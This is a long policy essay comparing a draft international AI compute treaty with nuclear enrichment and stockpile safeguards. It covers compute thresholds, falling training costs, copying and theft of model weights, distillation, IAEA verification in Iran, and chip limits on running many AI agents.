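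Ho's personal best guess, in the same Epoch AI post, is tenfold a year with post-training included. The 80 percent interval runs from 2 to 50, and Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Gundlach and others published a lower estimate in 2025, based on how fast the price of running open-weight models fell at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports this as a 3.22-fold fall a year after allowing for cheaper hardware, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75. That figure measures the cost of answers, so it doesn't replace Ho's, but it is a reason to take the lower half of Ho's interval seriously. Dario Amodei, who has seen a leading developer's private data, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

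In principle, a treaty could limit "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain and a much closer counterpart to SWU. But the efficiency gain is calculated from the test scores of finished models, so nobody would know it until after the training run that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

### Sixteen chips

The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 40 percent utilisation, such a cluster performs 16 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second. It reaches 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, which shortens these times to 7.3 days and two years. Under either set of assumptions, a banned run would take impractically long on unmonitored chips.

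But training takes less time as better methods reduce the compute required. A run of 10^24 FLOP uses about a third of the compute that went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that was near the state of the art in 2025. The table shows how long a developer would need on the same 16 chips to match what such a run achieves today, if they waited for better methods before starting.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Start now | Start in 1 year | Start in 2 years | Start in 4 years |
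|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (bottom of Ho's interval) | 5 years | 2.5 years | 15 months | 16 weeks |
| 3-fold (the usual figure) | 5 years | 20 months | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 5 years | 6 months | 18 days | 4 hours |
| 50-fold (top of the interval) | 5 years | 5 weeks | 17 hours | 25 seconds |

The middle of the table is the useful part. At the usual rate, the five-year job takes three weeks after four years, and at the best current estimate it takes three weeks after less than two years. The last entry is not a forecast, because no rate that fast could continue for four years. Even the four-hour figure depends on a long extrapolation.

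Models as capable as DeepSeek-V3 are already free to download, so it matters more how long the 16 chips would take to match today's largest models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would take the chips about 500 years. After four years of progress, they could match today's largest models in six years at the threefold rate, or in 18 days at the tenfold rate. The treaty's limit on small clusters would still work at the threefold rate but would have failed completely at the tenfold rate.

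Gundlach's slower rate for small runs is less reassuring here than it seems, because those runs used only around 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP is larger than the 2023 budgets at which most of the gains appear under their method.

### Does AI have a significant quantity or a breakout time?

The IAEA's significant quantity is partly a convention, and the US Department of Energy uses half the IAEA's figure for plutonium. But this difference is small, and both figures refer to the same event, a nuclear explosion. For AI, there is no agreement on the event. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build such a model, or be modified to do either. Each of these would need its own compute figure.

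An inspector can weigh 25 kg of uranium-235 without knowing who enriched it, but a single compute figure would not fit every developer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed to reach a given ability varied by a factor of up to 61 between developers.

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they call compute "an available proxy". They chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with current algorithms, and because it leaves some room for algorithms to improve. The threshold is therefore a safety margin around an unknown number, while the IAEA's margin is around a quantity that physicists can calculate.

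Without a significant quantity, breakout time has no fixed meaning either. One can write down the same kind of formula:

breakout time = (compute for a dangerous model − compute already in the weights) / (chips × speed × utilisation)

A data centre's capacity is as easy to estimate as a centrifuge plant's. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Used entirely for one training run at 40 percent utilisation, it would perform 6 × 10^20 operations per second and pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour. Breakout would take two days if a dangerous model required 10^26 FLOP, and more than six months if it required 10^28. Other governments might manage to respond in six months, but hardly in two days, and they could not learn how long they had by measuring the data centre.

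Subtracting the compute already used to train the weights does not work well either. A kilogram of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent always represents 4.66 SWU of the work towards a bomb, if the tails are the same, but existing weights may save a developer nearly all the work or very little, depending on which ability is missing and whether post-training that takes little compute can add it.

### Is the value of AI gradual or all-or-nothing?

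Horowitz and Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers in June 2025, think the search for such a number is misguided. They argue that a first nuclear weapon has all-or-nothing value, because even the oldest and crudest bomb changes a state's standing in the world. They see AI as more like aircraft carriers, engines or electricity, where usefulness depends on how well the technology performs. If they are right, no quantity of compute separates the states that have AI from those that don't.

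Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, and then AI would have an all-or-nothing effect as well. They consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. The draft treaty is meant to prevent this case, so the two sides disagree less about the logic than about whether superintelligence is a realistic prospect. Someone who thinks it is can accept everything they say about present-day AI and still want a strict limit.

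A similar point was central to Patel and Huang's argument over chip sales to China. Patel denied that there was "some key threshold of compute" and said that "any marginal compute is helpful". Huang had argued earlier in the interview that whatever threshold mattered for the cyberattacks Patel feared, China had "already reached that threshold and beyond". He said that Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview on a fairly ordinary amount of ordinary hardware, and that China had plenty of such hardware. He also said that better algorithms could bring tenfold gains, while chips improved by about 25 percent a year.

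If Patel is right, a treaty's limit on compute doesn't need to be in exactly the right place, because every reduction in compute means a somewhat weaker model or a later one. If a little compute gets past the limit, the limit loses only a little of its effect. If Huang is right, a limit on new chips comes too late for this particular danger, though it could still matter for abilities that need more compute than China has.

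Patel's view better fits the measurements of overall capability, which rises smoothly with compute. A particular ability can still arrive fairly suddenly, as when a model's skill improves smoothly until it can find flaws that human experts have missed. So the lack of an AI equivalent to the significant quantity hurts a treaty most if the danger is all-or-nothing. The treaty's compute limit would then have to stay below a threshold that nobody knows and that falls each year.

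### A rough limit that falls over time

The best defence of compute limits is that they only have to separate the few developers who might build something dangerous from the many who could not. Compute does this tolerably well at any given time, even if it does not measure progress towards danger as SWU does. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes advances by the leading models mainly to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while shared improvements in algorithms contributed a factor of 7.5. A developer confined to 10^24 FLOP would be far behind one using 10^26.

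Critics mostly object to fixed limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The draft treaty, however, allows limits to be lowered as methods improve. Its technical body would monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and test the resulting models, partly to see how fast algorithms were improving. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit immediately.

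An emergency change would expire after 30 days unless the treaty's council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. If they failed to agree, the old, higher limit would return. At Ho's tenfold rate, the limit would have to fall by about a sixth every month to keep the banned abilities out of reach, so the two governments would be renegotiating almost constantly. The Iran deal needed no such revisions because 3.67 percent uranium does not become more useful for bombs over time.

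The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall as well. To keep the five-year job at five years, the limit would have to drop from 16 chips to five after one year at the threefold rate, and to fewer than two after two years. At the tenfold rate, it would drop below two within the first year. Scher and colleagues already expect a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce, and chose it partly because a lower one would be harder still. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023, the same computing power will cost about $100,000 in 2029, and many more people will own it.

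Large clusters pose the same problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that at the threefold rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors who monitored 10,000-chip sites in 2022 would have had to monitor every 1,000-chip site as well by 2024.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask which enforcement measures would fail first as limits fall. They define an "enforcement breaking point" as the level at which a given measure stops working. Finding hidden clusters fails first. Tracking new chips from the factory and watching known sites keep working fairly well because inspectors deal with each chip individually, though the cost rises as more people become able to break the rules.

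The alternative is to slow the improvement in methods. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research to hold development back for more than a few months. They might track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Such controls are easier to enforce while fairly few people can advance the field, but they would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Epoch AI has found early signs that AI is speeding up programming at OpenAI. Contributors to OpenAI's coding tool completed a very demanding piece of code on about 2 percent of working days, and that share rose to 8 percent within a year.

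The limit alone might achieve part of this. If the best inventions help only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues believe, developers who could not run large ones would gain less from known inventions and would struggle to recognise new ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large runs but suggests that a long shortage of compute could redirect research towards small runs, which academic laboratories already try to use well. No one has observed the field under such a limit, so there is no evidence yet on which effect would be stronger.

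Either way, a compute limit becomes outdated as training methods improve, while a uranium limit does not. The draft treaty sets its monitored limit at a hundredth of its banned one, a gap that progress would close in about two years at the tenfold rate and four at the threefold rate. After that, training runs that now need approval would produce models as capable as those from runs the treaty now bans. Barnett expects that if progress continued unchecked, compute limits would eventually become unworkable, for example once a single consumer graphics card was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

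## What becomes of a stockpile limit when the product can be copied?

A limit on compute restricts how much work a developer may do. The Iran deal limited both enrichment work and its product, the stockpile of enriched uranium. An AI treaty could likewise limit which weights a country may hold. That would avoid one weakness of compute limits, because inspectors could test a finished model however little compute it took to make. But the cap on uranium worked because uranium is a physical substance that nobody can copy.

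### How inspectors account for uranium

The operator of a nuclear plant keeps a ledger of all the uranium that enters and leaves, and about once a year measures everything on the site. IAEA inspectors check the ledger against their own measurements with a simple balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Enrichment moves uranium-235 from one stream to another without creating or destroying it, so the amount that enters a plant should equal the amount that leaves or remains, apart from measurement error. Inspectors draw up one balance for all the uranium and another for the uranium-235 alone, which is far more sensitive. Making 1 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium takes about 218 kg of natural uranium. If an operator hid that kilogram, less than half a percent of the total uranium would be missing, but 58 percent of the uranium-235 would be.

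The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 0.2 percent at an enrichment plant. A plant that fuels one large power reactor takes in roughly 1,400 kg of uranium-235 a year, so the error is about 3 kg. A loss of 75 kg of uranium-235, the significant quantity for low-enriched uranium, would stand out. At a plant forty times as large, the error would be about 110 kg, and inspectors could miss that loss if they relied on the material balance alone. They therefore also seal containers, install cameras and visit between inventories to keep an unbroken record, which they call "continuity of knowledge".

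The same bookkeeping lets a state show that it has given up a surplus. On 28 December 2015, a ship left Iran for Russia with more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and Iran received natural uranium in exchange. John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, said the shipment had more than tripled Iran's breakout time, which had been two to three months. The transfer reduced Iran's stock by the amount shipped, and inspectors could weigh what was left. In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had met its commitments, and the other parties lifted sanctions.

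Iran could also have diluted the surplus. Mixing 1 kg of 3.67 percent uranium with 7.2 kg of tails at 0.3 percent gives 8.2 kg of uranium at the natural level. This undoes the 4.66 SWU of work that went into the kilogram, and Iran would have to run the centrifuges again to replace it.

### The same steps with a file

Suppose a treaty required a country to send a surplus model abroad. Sending a file copies it, and the original stays where it was until someone deletes it. In the inspectors' balance, the country starts with one copy, ships one and still has one, so the material unaccounted for is minus one. In a uranium inventory, that result would point to a faulty scale or a false record, but for model weights it means only that nobody has deleted the original.

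A secret copy is worse for the inspectors because it doesn't change the balance. An operator who copies the weights to an undeclared drive still has the declared file, so the inspectors count one copy in the opening stock and one in the closing stock. The difference is zero, as it would be if the operator had made no copy.

Diluting a model runs into the same difficulty. A developer can overwrite the weights with random numbers, or train the model further to remove a dangerous ability, but neither change affects other copies. Inspectors can confirm that a drive was destroyed by watching an operator shred it, but to confirm that no copy of the model remains, they would have to search every device the file might have reached, including those in other countries and those they don't know exist.

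Inspectors can search for copies of a model with software that calculates a short code from a file, called a hash, and looks for the same code elsewhere. But changing a single weight changes the hash. Rounding the weights to save space also changes it, though rounding hardly affects what the model can do. Inspectors could use looser comparisons, but only on storage they were allowed to examine.

Inspectors can hope to document the creation of a model, since a large training run occupies many chips for weeks or months. Such records would show which models a country had made, but not how many copies it kept. For a stockpile limit, the number of copies matters less than whether the country has any. The Iran deal could allow 300 kg of enriched uranium because that was too little for one bomb without other feed. No similar allowance would be harmless for a forbidden model, because one copy contains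 everything the model can do. A treaty would have to ban every copy, and inspectors cannot confirm that a country has none.

Copying is also fast. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a line carrying 10 gigabits per second can move in a little over 13 minutes. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the largest models that anyone can download, with 3 trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per weight, the same line would move it in 40 minutes, and a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take less than three days. Each person who receives it can pass it on just as easily.

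### Leaked designs and leaked weights

Information about nuclear weapons can leak too. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold Libya a bomb design and centrifuge equipment, but Libya never got close to a bomb. Sastry and colleagues conclude from such cases that a weapon design is easy to copy but often isn't enough to build a weapon, because its holder must still produce the material. They consider released model weights different because someone with only moderate skill in machine learning can use them without repeating the expensive training.

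The argument holds, but stolen uranium is a better comparison than a leaked design. A thief with 25 kg of uranium-235 in weapons-grade form has also skipped the expensive step, enrichment. Turning the material into a weapon then takes a month to a year, by the estimates Holdren cites. But the uranium's owner has lost 25 kg and will find out at the next inventory, and the thief can't supply a hundred other buyers with the same 25 kg. The owner of stolen weights still has a complete set and may not know that anyone else has one.

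Someone with a copy of a model's weights still needs chips to run it, though far fewer than its developer used. What else they need to cause harm depends on the kind of harm. To make a pathogen with the model's help, they would also need a laboratory, materials and practical skill, so a treaty's compute limit is only one of several barriers. Using the model to find and exploit software flaws would require little more than the chips and an internet connection.

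Someone who copies a model's weights lacks the means to make the next model, because the weights do not come with the training data, the code or the staff who know what failed during development. A bomb design is nearly the opposite, since it provides the instructions but not the material. A leak of weights therefore gives the recipient the model's current abilities more than the ability to build future models, although the recipient can improve the leaked model with post-training.

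### Models that developers publish

Much of the spread of AI models happens openly. In their AI Frontiers essay, Horowitz and Kahn point out that trained models are software and that companies have commercial reasons to make them widely available. No state has a similar reason to distribute highly enriched uranium.

The best models people can download are now only months behind the ones companies keep to themselves. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days after closed models open-weight models reached the same scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. Epoch AI, using its own capability index, also estimates that the leading open-weight models lag by an average of three months.

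These are lags in test scores, and a model can match another's average score while lacking a particular dangerous skill. Still, if the pattern continues, a government that wants to keep an ability from becoming publicly available has about three months from the day a closed model first shows it. It might have much less, since only the developer's choice prevents the model from being published on the first day.

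A treaty could forbid developers to publish the weights of models above some level, and detecting violations would take hardly any inspection, because developers announce what they publish. But publication can't be reversed, whereas a recipient of enriched uranium exported in breach of an agreement can send it back. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown notices, but the copies remained in circulation.

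### Stolen weights

There is much less public evidence about theft. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The secrets concerned the hardware and software of Google's data centres, which would help a rival train models but are not model weights. In April 2026, the magazine Security Management reported that Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos, a model it was withholding from the public. Using a model is also different from possessing a copy, because the company can close the user's account.

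There may have been more thefts than the short list of cases suggests, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The best-known assessment of the defences is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from RAND, an American policy institute. It ranks possible defences in five levels by how capable an attacker each could stop, and concludes that protecting weights from the most capable states would require far more investment over several years.

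Companies have strengthened their defences against the theft of model weights. In 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. The limit takes advantage of file size, the one property of weights that resembles physical bulk. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes eleven and a half days to copy out, instead of 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, which gives someone time to notice. The answers a model sends to its users are much smaller, so the limit need not delay them.

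### Distillation

Through distillation, a rival can acquire some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, without access to its weights. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) gives a small example from a November 2024 paper. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and compiled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used this data set, which would fit in an email attachment, to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

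Uranium enrichment has no equivalent to distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. A country that buys reactor fuel can burn it or, with centrifuges, enrich it further, but owning the fuel doesn't help it make more. Distillation also weakens the policy of selling access to models while withholding the chips, because any customer can collect training data. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in which researchers used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems.

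In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The American agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work. According to the advisory, Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

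The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. The same objection applies to counts of training compute, since a distilled model benefits from computation that someone else performed and that its own total leaves out.

Sources disagree about whether distillation explains most of China's progress. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models give a new model an efficient start in learning to reason, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress.

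The effect probably varies by company. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reviewed the figures Anthropic disclosed about use of its models, which included more than 3.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and more than 13 million by MiniMax. But it expected DeepSeek's use to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. The advisory, which draws on more than Anthropic's figures, portrays DeepSeek much less favorably.

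Kimi K3.1 Pro is an imperfect test of whether Chinese models depend on distillation, because it is K3 with more post-training. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, takes it as evidence that they don't, since it appeared after American companies had tightened their defences against the practice. Moonshot had earlier attributed K3's gains to new architecture. But if the advisory is right about K3, K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had learned from Claude. A better test would be a model that a Chinese company trained from scratch after losing access.

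Even that test may soon be hard to run. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers themselves. A developer could then learn from an American model indirectly, through a Chinese one that anyone can download, and nobody could say with confidence where an ability had come from.

Distillation has limits. Reuters notes that it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, or remove the need for advanced chips. A White House memorandum of April 2026 went further and said that distilled models only appear to perform comparably, on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, and gave the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as an example. Even with these limits,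 distillation matters for a treaty because it lets a developer with limited compute get more out of it, and it works best on the abilities that another company has put on sale.

### Can secrecy do the work of a stockpile limit?

Defenders of the comparison can reply that states don't need to count copies if the copies never spread. The weights of the newest models sit in a limited number of data centres, controlled by a few companies that have strong commercial reasons to protect them. A company can also decline to sell access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, which removes most opportunities for distillation. Sastry and colleagues treat the danger of released weights as a reason for strong security and early rules, and they still favour governing compute.

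Securing the weights works well against thieves and small groups. It does much less for a treaty between rivals, where the suspected party is the owner. If the United States and China agreed to give up a certain model, excellent security at an American company would keep the weights from China, but it would not show China that the company had deleted them. It might even make verification harder, since a facility built to keep out foreign intelligence services is difficult to open to foreign inspectors.

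Another reply is that a copied model falls behind newer ones within months, whereas a stockpile of uranium-235, which has a half-life of about 700 million years, keeps its value for as long as anyone guards it. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that when the model appeared in October, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index, against 58 for the best closed model. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by 4 December it trailed by about 11 to 12 points. A change in the index may account for part of the difference, but a thief who took the best model in October would not have had the best one for long.

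A model's ageing matters most to someone who wants a lead over competitors. It also helps defenders if they use newer models to find and repair the flaws that an older one could exploit. But the old model keeps all its abilities, so one that can guide someone through making a pathogen can still do so after a better model comes out.

The owner can also slow a model's ageing by training it further. K3.1 Pro, released only three months after K3, was the same model with more post-training. Moonshot has the chips and skilled staff to do this. Most people who download a model don't, but a state that secretly kept a copy probably would.

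A successful treaty would weaken this reply further. Models become outdated because developers keep making better ones. If states stopped training above some limit, the best model made before the treaty would remain the best, and a hidden copy of it would become more valuable relative to anything the holder's rivals could legally build. A ban on new training would therefore protect less well against existing models than against future ones.

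### Iran's unverified uranium

Accounting for uranium has not been routine since June 2025, at least in Iran, although critics who say that weights are impossible to account for sometimes imply that it is. The IAEA's figure of 440.9 kg for Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent is an estimate for 13 June 2025, the day the Israeli bombing began. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) describes a September 2026 report in which the IAEA wrote that it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location.

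Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) notes that IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to verify such material every month. By November 2026 they had not done so for about seventeen months. Since the war of June 2025, the only Iranian site they have inspected is the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent. Iran says it can't discuss further inspections while the United States threatens to attack its nuclear sites again. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and has asked the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential.

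Satellites have not made up for inspectors' lack of access. In February 2026 the IAEA reported activity at the Natanz and Fordow enrichment sites but could not confirm its purpose without access (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*, 2026). The agency also does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the stockpile for a year and a half (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

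The stockpile is also small enough to hide. As uranium hexafluoride it weighs about 650 kg, and as a solid it would fill about 130 litres, though for safety Iran has to divide it among many containers. A few vehicles could move it. So conservation of mass does not help inspectors who are not allowed in, and a treaty on uranium depends on access just as a treaty on model weights would.

Uranium differs from a product that can be copied because inspectors can check a declared stockpile years after it was made. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, after secretly building six bombs and dismantling them. IAEA inspectors had to reconstruct many years of production at its enrichment plant from operating records and the remaining uranium. They found discrepancies at first, but by 1993 they considered the declared amount of highly enriched uranium consistent with what the plant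 could have made.

Inspectors in Iran could start in the same way, by weighing what they find and comparing it with 440.9 kg. If they found 400 kg, they would know to look for the other 40.9 kg. If Iran had enriched some of it further, the product and the tails together would still have to contain all the original uranium-235. The accounts may never balance exactly, because the bombing could have buried or scattered some of the material, but each container that inspectors recover will reduce the amount still in doubt. With a model's weights, inspectors who found the declared copy intact after a year and a half would learn nothing about how many other copies existed.

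## What follows from the fact that running a model does not use it up?

A nuclear power plant has to keep buying fuel because most of the uranium-235 in a fuel rod is gone after a few years in the reactor, and the operator has to replace the rod. A bomb also destroys its own core. The Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kg of enriched uranium, of which less than a kilogram split, and the explosion scattered the rest. Every use reduces the stock, so a state has to continue enriching uranium if it wants to keep using it.

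Running a model does not change its weights, because the chips only read them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) explains that a developer therefore pays for training once per generation of models, and that inference becomes the main continuing cost as weights spread freely.

For reactor fuel, a yearly limit on production is also a limit on use. A plant that can only just supply one power reactor cannot fuel a second. If a treaty allowed a country one large training run a year, the country could run the resulting model for a hundred users or a billion, for years, and none of that use would count against the limit. After five years it would have five models and would probably use the best one for most purposes. A production limit on models can slow the growth of their abilities, but it does not restrict how much people use existing models.

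It may also miss most of the computation. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, so total computation for inference exceeds that for training once a model has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the earlier example of a model with 200 billion weights trained on 26 trillion tokens, that happens at about 78 trillion tokens.

### A finished model still needs chips

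Destroying all of a state's enrichment plants would leave any bomb it had already built in working order, because a finished bomb doesn't need centrifuges. A trained model still needs chips every time it runs.

Limits on chips therefore restrict both the making and the use of models, whereas limits on centrifuges can restrict only the making of bombs. The restriction on use still applies after a model's weights spread, because anyone who downloads the model gets all its abilities but can run only as many copies as their chips allow. If a government takes chips out of service, it reduces the possible use of every model in the country, including copies inspectors have never found.

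Scher and colleagues make little deliberate use of this fact in their draft treaty. The treaty would let existing models keep running on chips at monitored sites, but its limit of 16 H100-equivalents elsewhere would also restrict unmonitored use. The more copies of a model each chip can run, the looser that restriction is.

### How many copies a chip can run

A running copy, in this sense, is one agent with its own task and its own record of what it has read and done. It doesn't need its own set of weights. A server loads the weights once and works on many agents' tasks in parallel, and each agent takes up some memory and a share of the chips' time. The number of copies is then

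running copies = chips × (tokens per second per chip) / (tokens per second per copy)

The middle term varies with the model, the chip, the software and the task, so it has to come from measurement. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test built for this. It replays recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed problems in public software, some of them 200 turns long, and adds agents until the system can no longer serve each one at a set speed. The first model tested was DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. At 30 tokens per second, which is faster than anyone reads, NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents for each of its GB300 chips and 1.4 for each H200, a chip from the previous generation. That gives these requirements:

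| Agents running at once | GB300 chips needed | H200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 710 |
| 10,000 | 170 | 7,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 17,400 | 714,000 |

The gap between the GB300 and the H200 is probably exaggerated. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s and warns that they may have more room for improvement. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) also suggests this. It reports that a carefully tuned server of eight H20s, which do arithmetic far more slowly than H200s, produced 4,670 tokens per second. That is enough for about 19 streams of 30 tokens per second on each chip, though the test conditions were different.

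The GB300 figure may not carry over to other work either. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* measured a slightly older chip, the B200, on ordinary chat with about eight tokens of input for each token of output. At 30 tokens per second per user, the chip handled a total of 2,178 tokens per second. About 242 of those were output, enough for eight users. Coding agents are easier to serve in some ways, because the server can reuse text it has already processed and the agents pause while their tools run. For recent chips, then, the formula is accurate to within a factor of ten.

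The chips can also be measured by how much human work they could replace. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compared the tokens that OpenAI's models could process in a day with the equivalent number for a person reading, thinking and writing. It estimated the equivalent of about 7 million workers in late 2025, but only for tasks the models could do at the time.

Treaties would count chips in H100-equivalents, which measure speed at arithmetic, but these measurements show that chips can differ far more in how many agents they serve. A GB300 counts as two and a half to four H200s, depending on the length of the numbers used, yet it served 41 times as many agents. Much of the difference comes from memory, software and the fast links among the 72 chips in a GB300 rack. The draft treaty's limit would allow sixteen H200s, which count as 16 H100-equivalents and would run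 about 22 agents. It would also allow four to six GB300s, which could run 230 to 350 agents if they performed as well as chips in a full rack, though that is doubtful. A treaty meant to limit use would need a second unit, based on tokens per second, whereas a limit on enrichment needs only the SWU.

### Does the number of copies matter?

Patel argued in the interview with Huang that an attacker with a million AI hackers is much more dangerous than one with a thousand. By the benchmark figures, running a thousand on H200s would take a large room of chips, while running a million would take one of the biggest data centres in the world. Patel gave no evidence for the claim, but it is plausible for hacking, because copies can search different programs for flaws without waiting for one another.

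Defenders could also run a million copies. In the same interview, Huang expected a capable agent to be surrounded by thousands of others that keep it safe. A cap on chips would limit those defensive agents too, so it would reduce the danger only if attackers gain more than defenders do from running many copies, or if defenders keep the monitored chips and attackers are left with the rest.

The clearest example of what many copies can do is a proof that OpenAI published in September 2026. It shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down and produce infinite speeds, and it settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, using about 130 billion output tokens. If all the agents ran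 throughout, each produced an average of about 41 tokens per second, close to the speed in the benchmark.

That is 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of work for a single agent. Sixteen H200s running 22 agents would need four and a half years to do as much, assuming OpenAI's model takes as little compute to run as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it probably takes more. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". At SemiAnalysis' retail price of $2.60 an hour, even $1 million would rent about 4,400 B200s for the 88 hours.

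But the same project also produced a major result with far fewer agents. Nearly 100 of them worked for about 50 hours to settle a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. On the same assumption, sixteen H200s could do that much work in nine days, so a chip ceiling that delayed the larger result by years would have delayed the smaller one by about a week. Nobody tried the Navier–Stokes problem with 1,000 agents, so we don't know how much longer they would have taken. Some of the speed also came from good direction, because OpenAI gave the Navier–Stokes agents the Euler solution as a starting point and passed useful ideas between groups.

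The agents also needed little communication. They sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, or between eight and nine a second in total. An ordinary internet connection could carry that many if the messages were of normal length. Chips running separate agents can therefore sit in different buildings, unlike the chips in a training run. A limit on the size of each cluster would restrict large-scale use much less than a limit on the total number of chips a country or group may hold outside monitored sites.

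### A ceiling that rises by itself

A limit on the total number of chips would still allow more AI use every year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* stresses that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. At the 3.22-fold yearly rate given earlier, the 16 chips that now run 22 agents could run about 750 agents of the same ability after three years.

Most of that gain requires new models that do the same work with less computation, so a treaty that stopped large training runs would slow the gain. Better serving software would still help with existing models. Artificial Analysis saw setups for running DeepSeek V4 Pro improve almost daily after its release.

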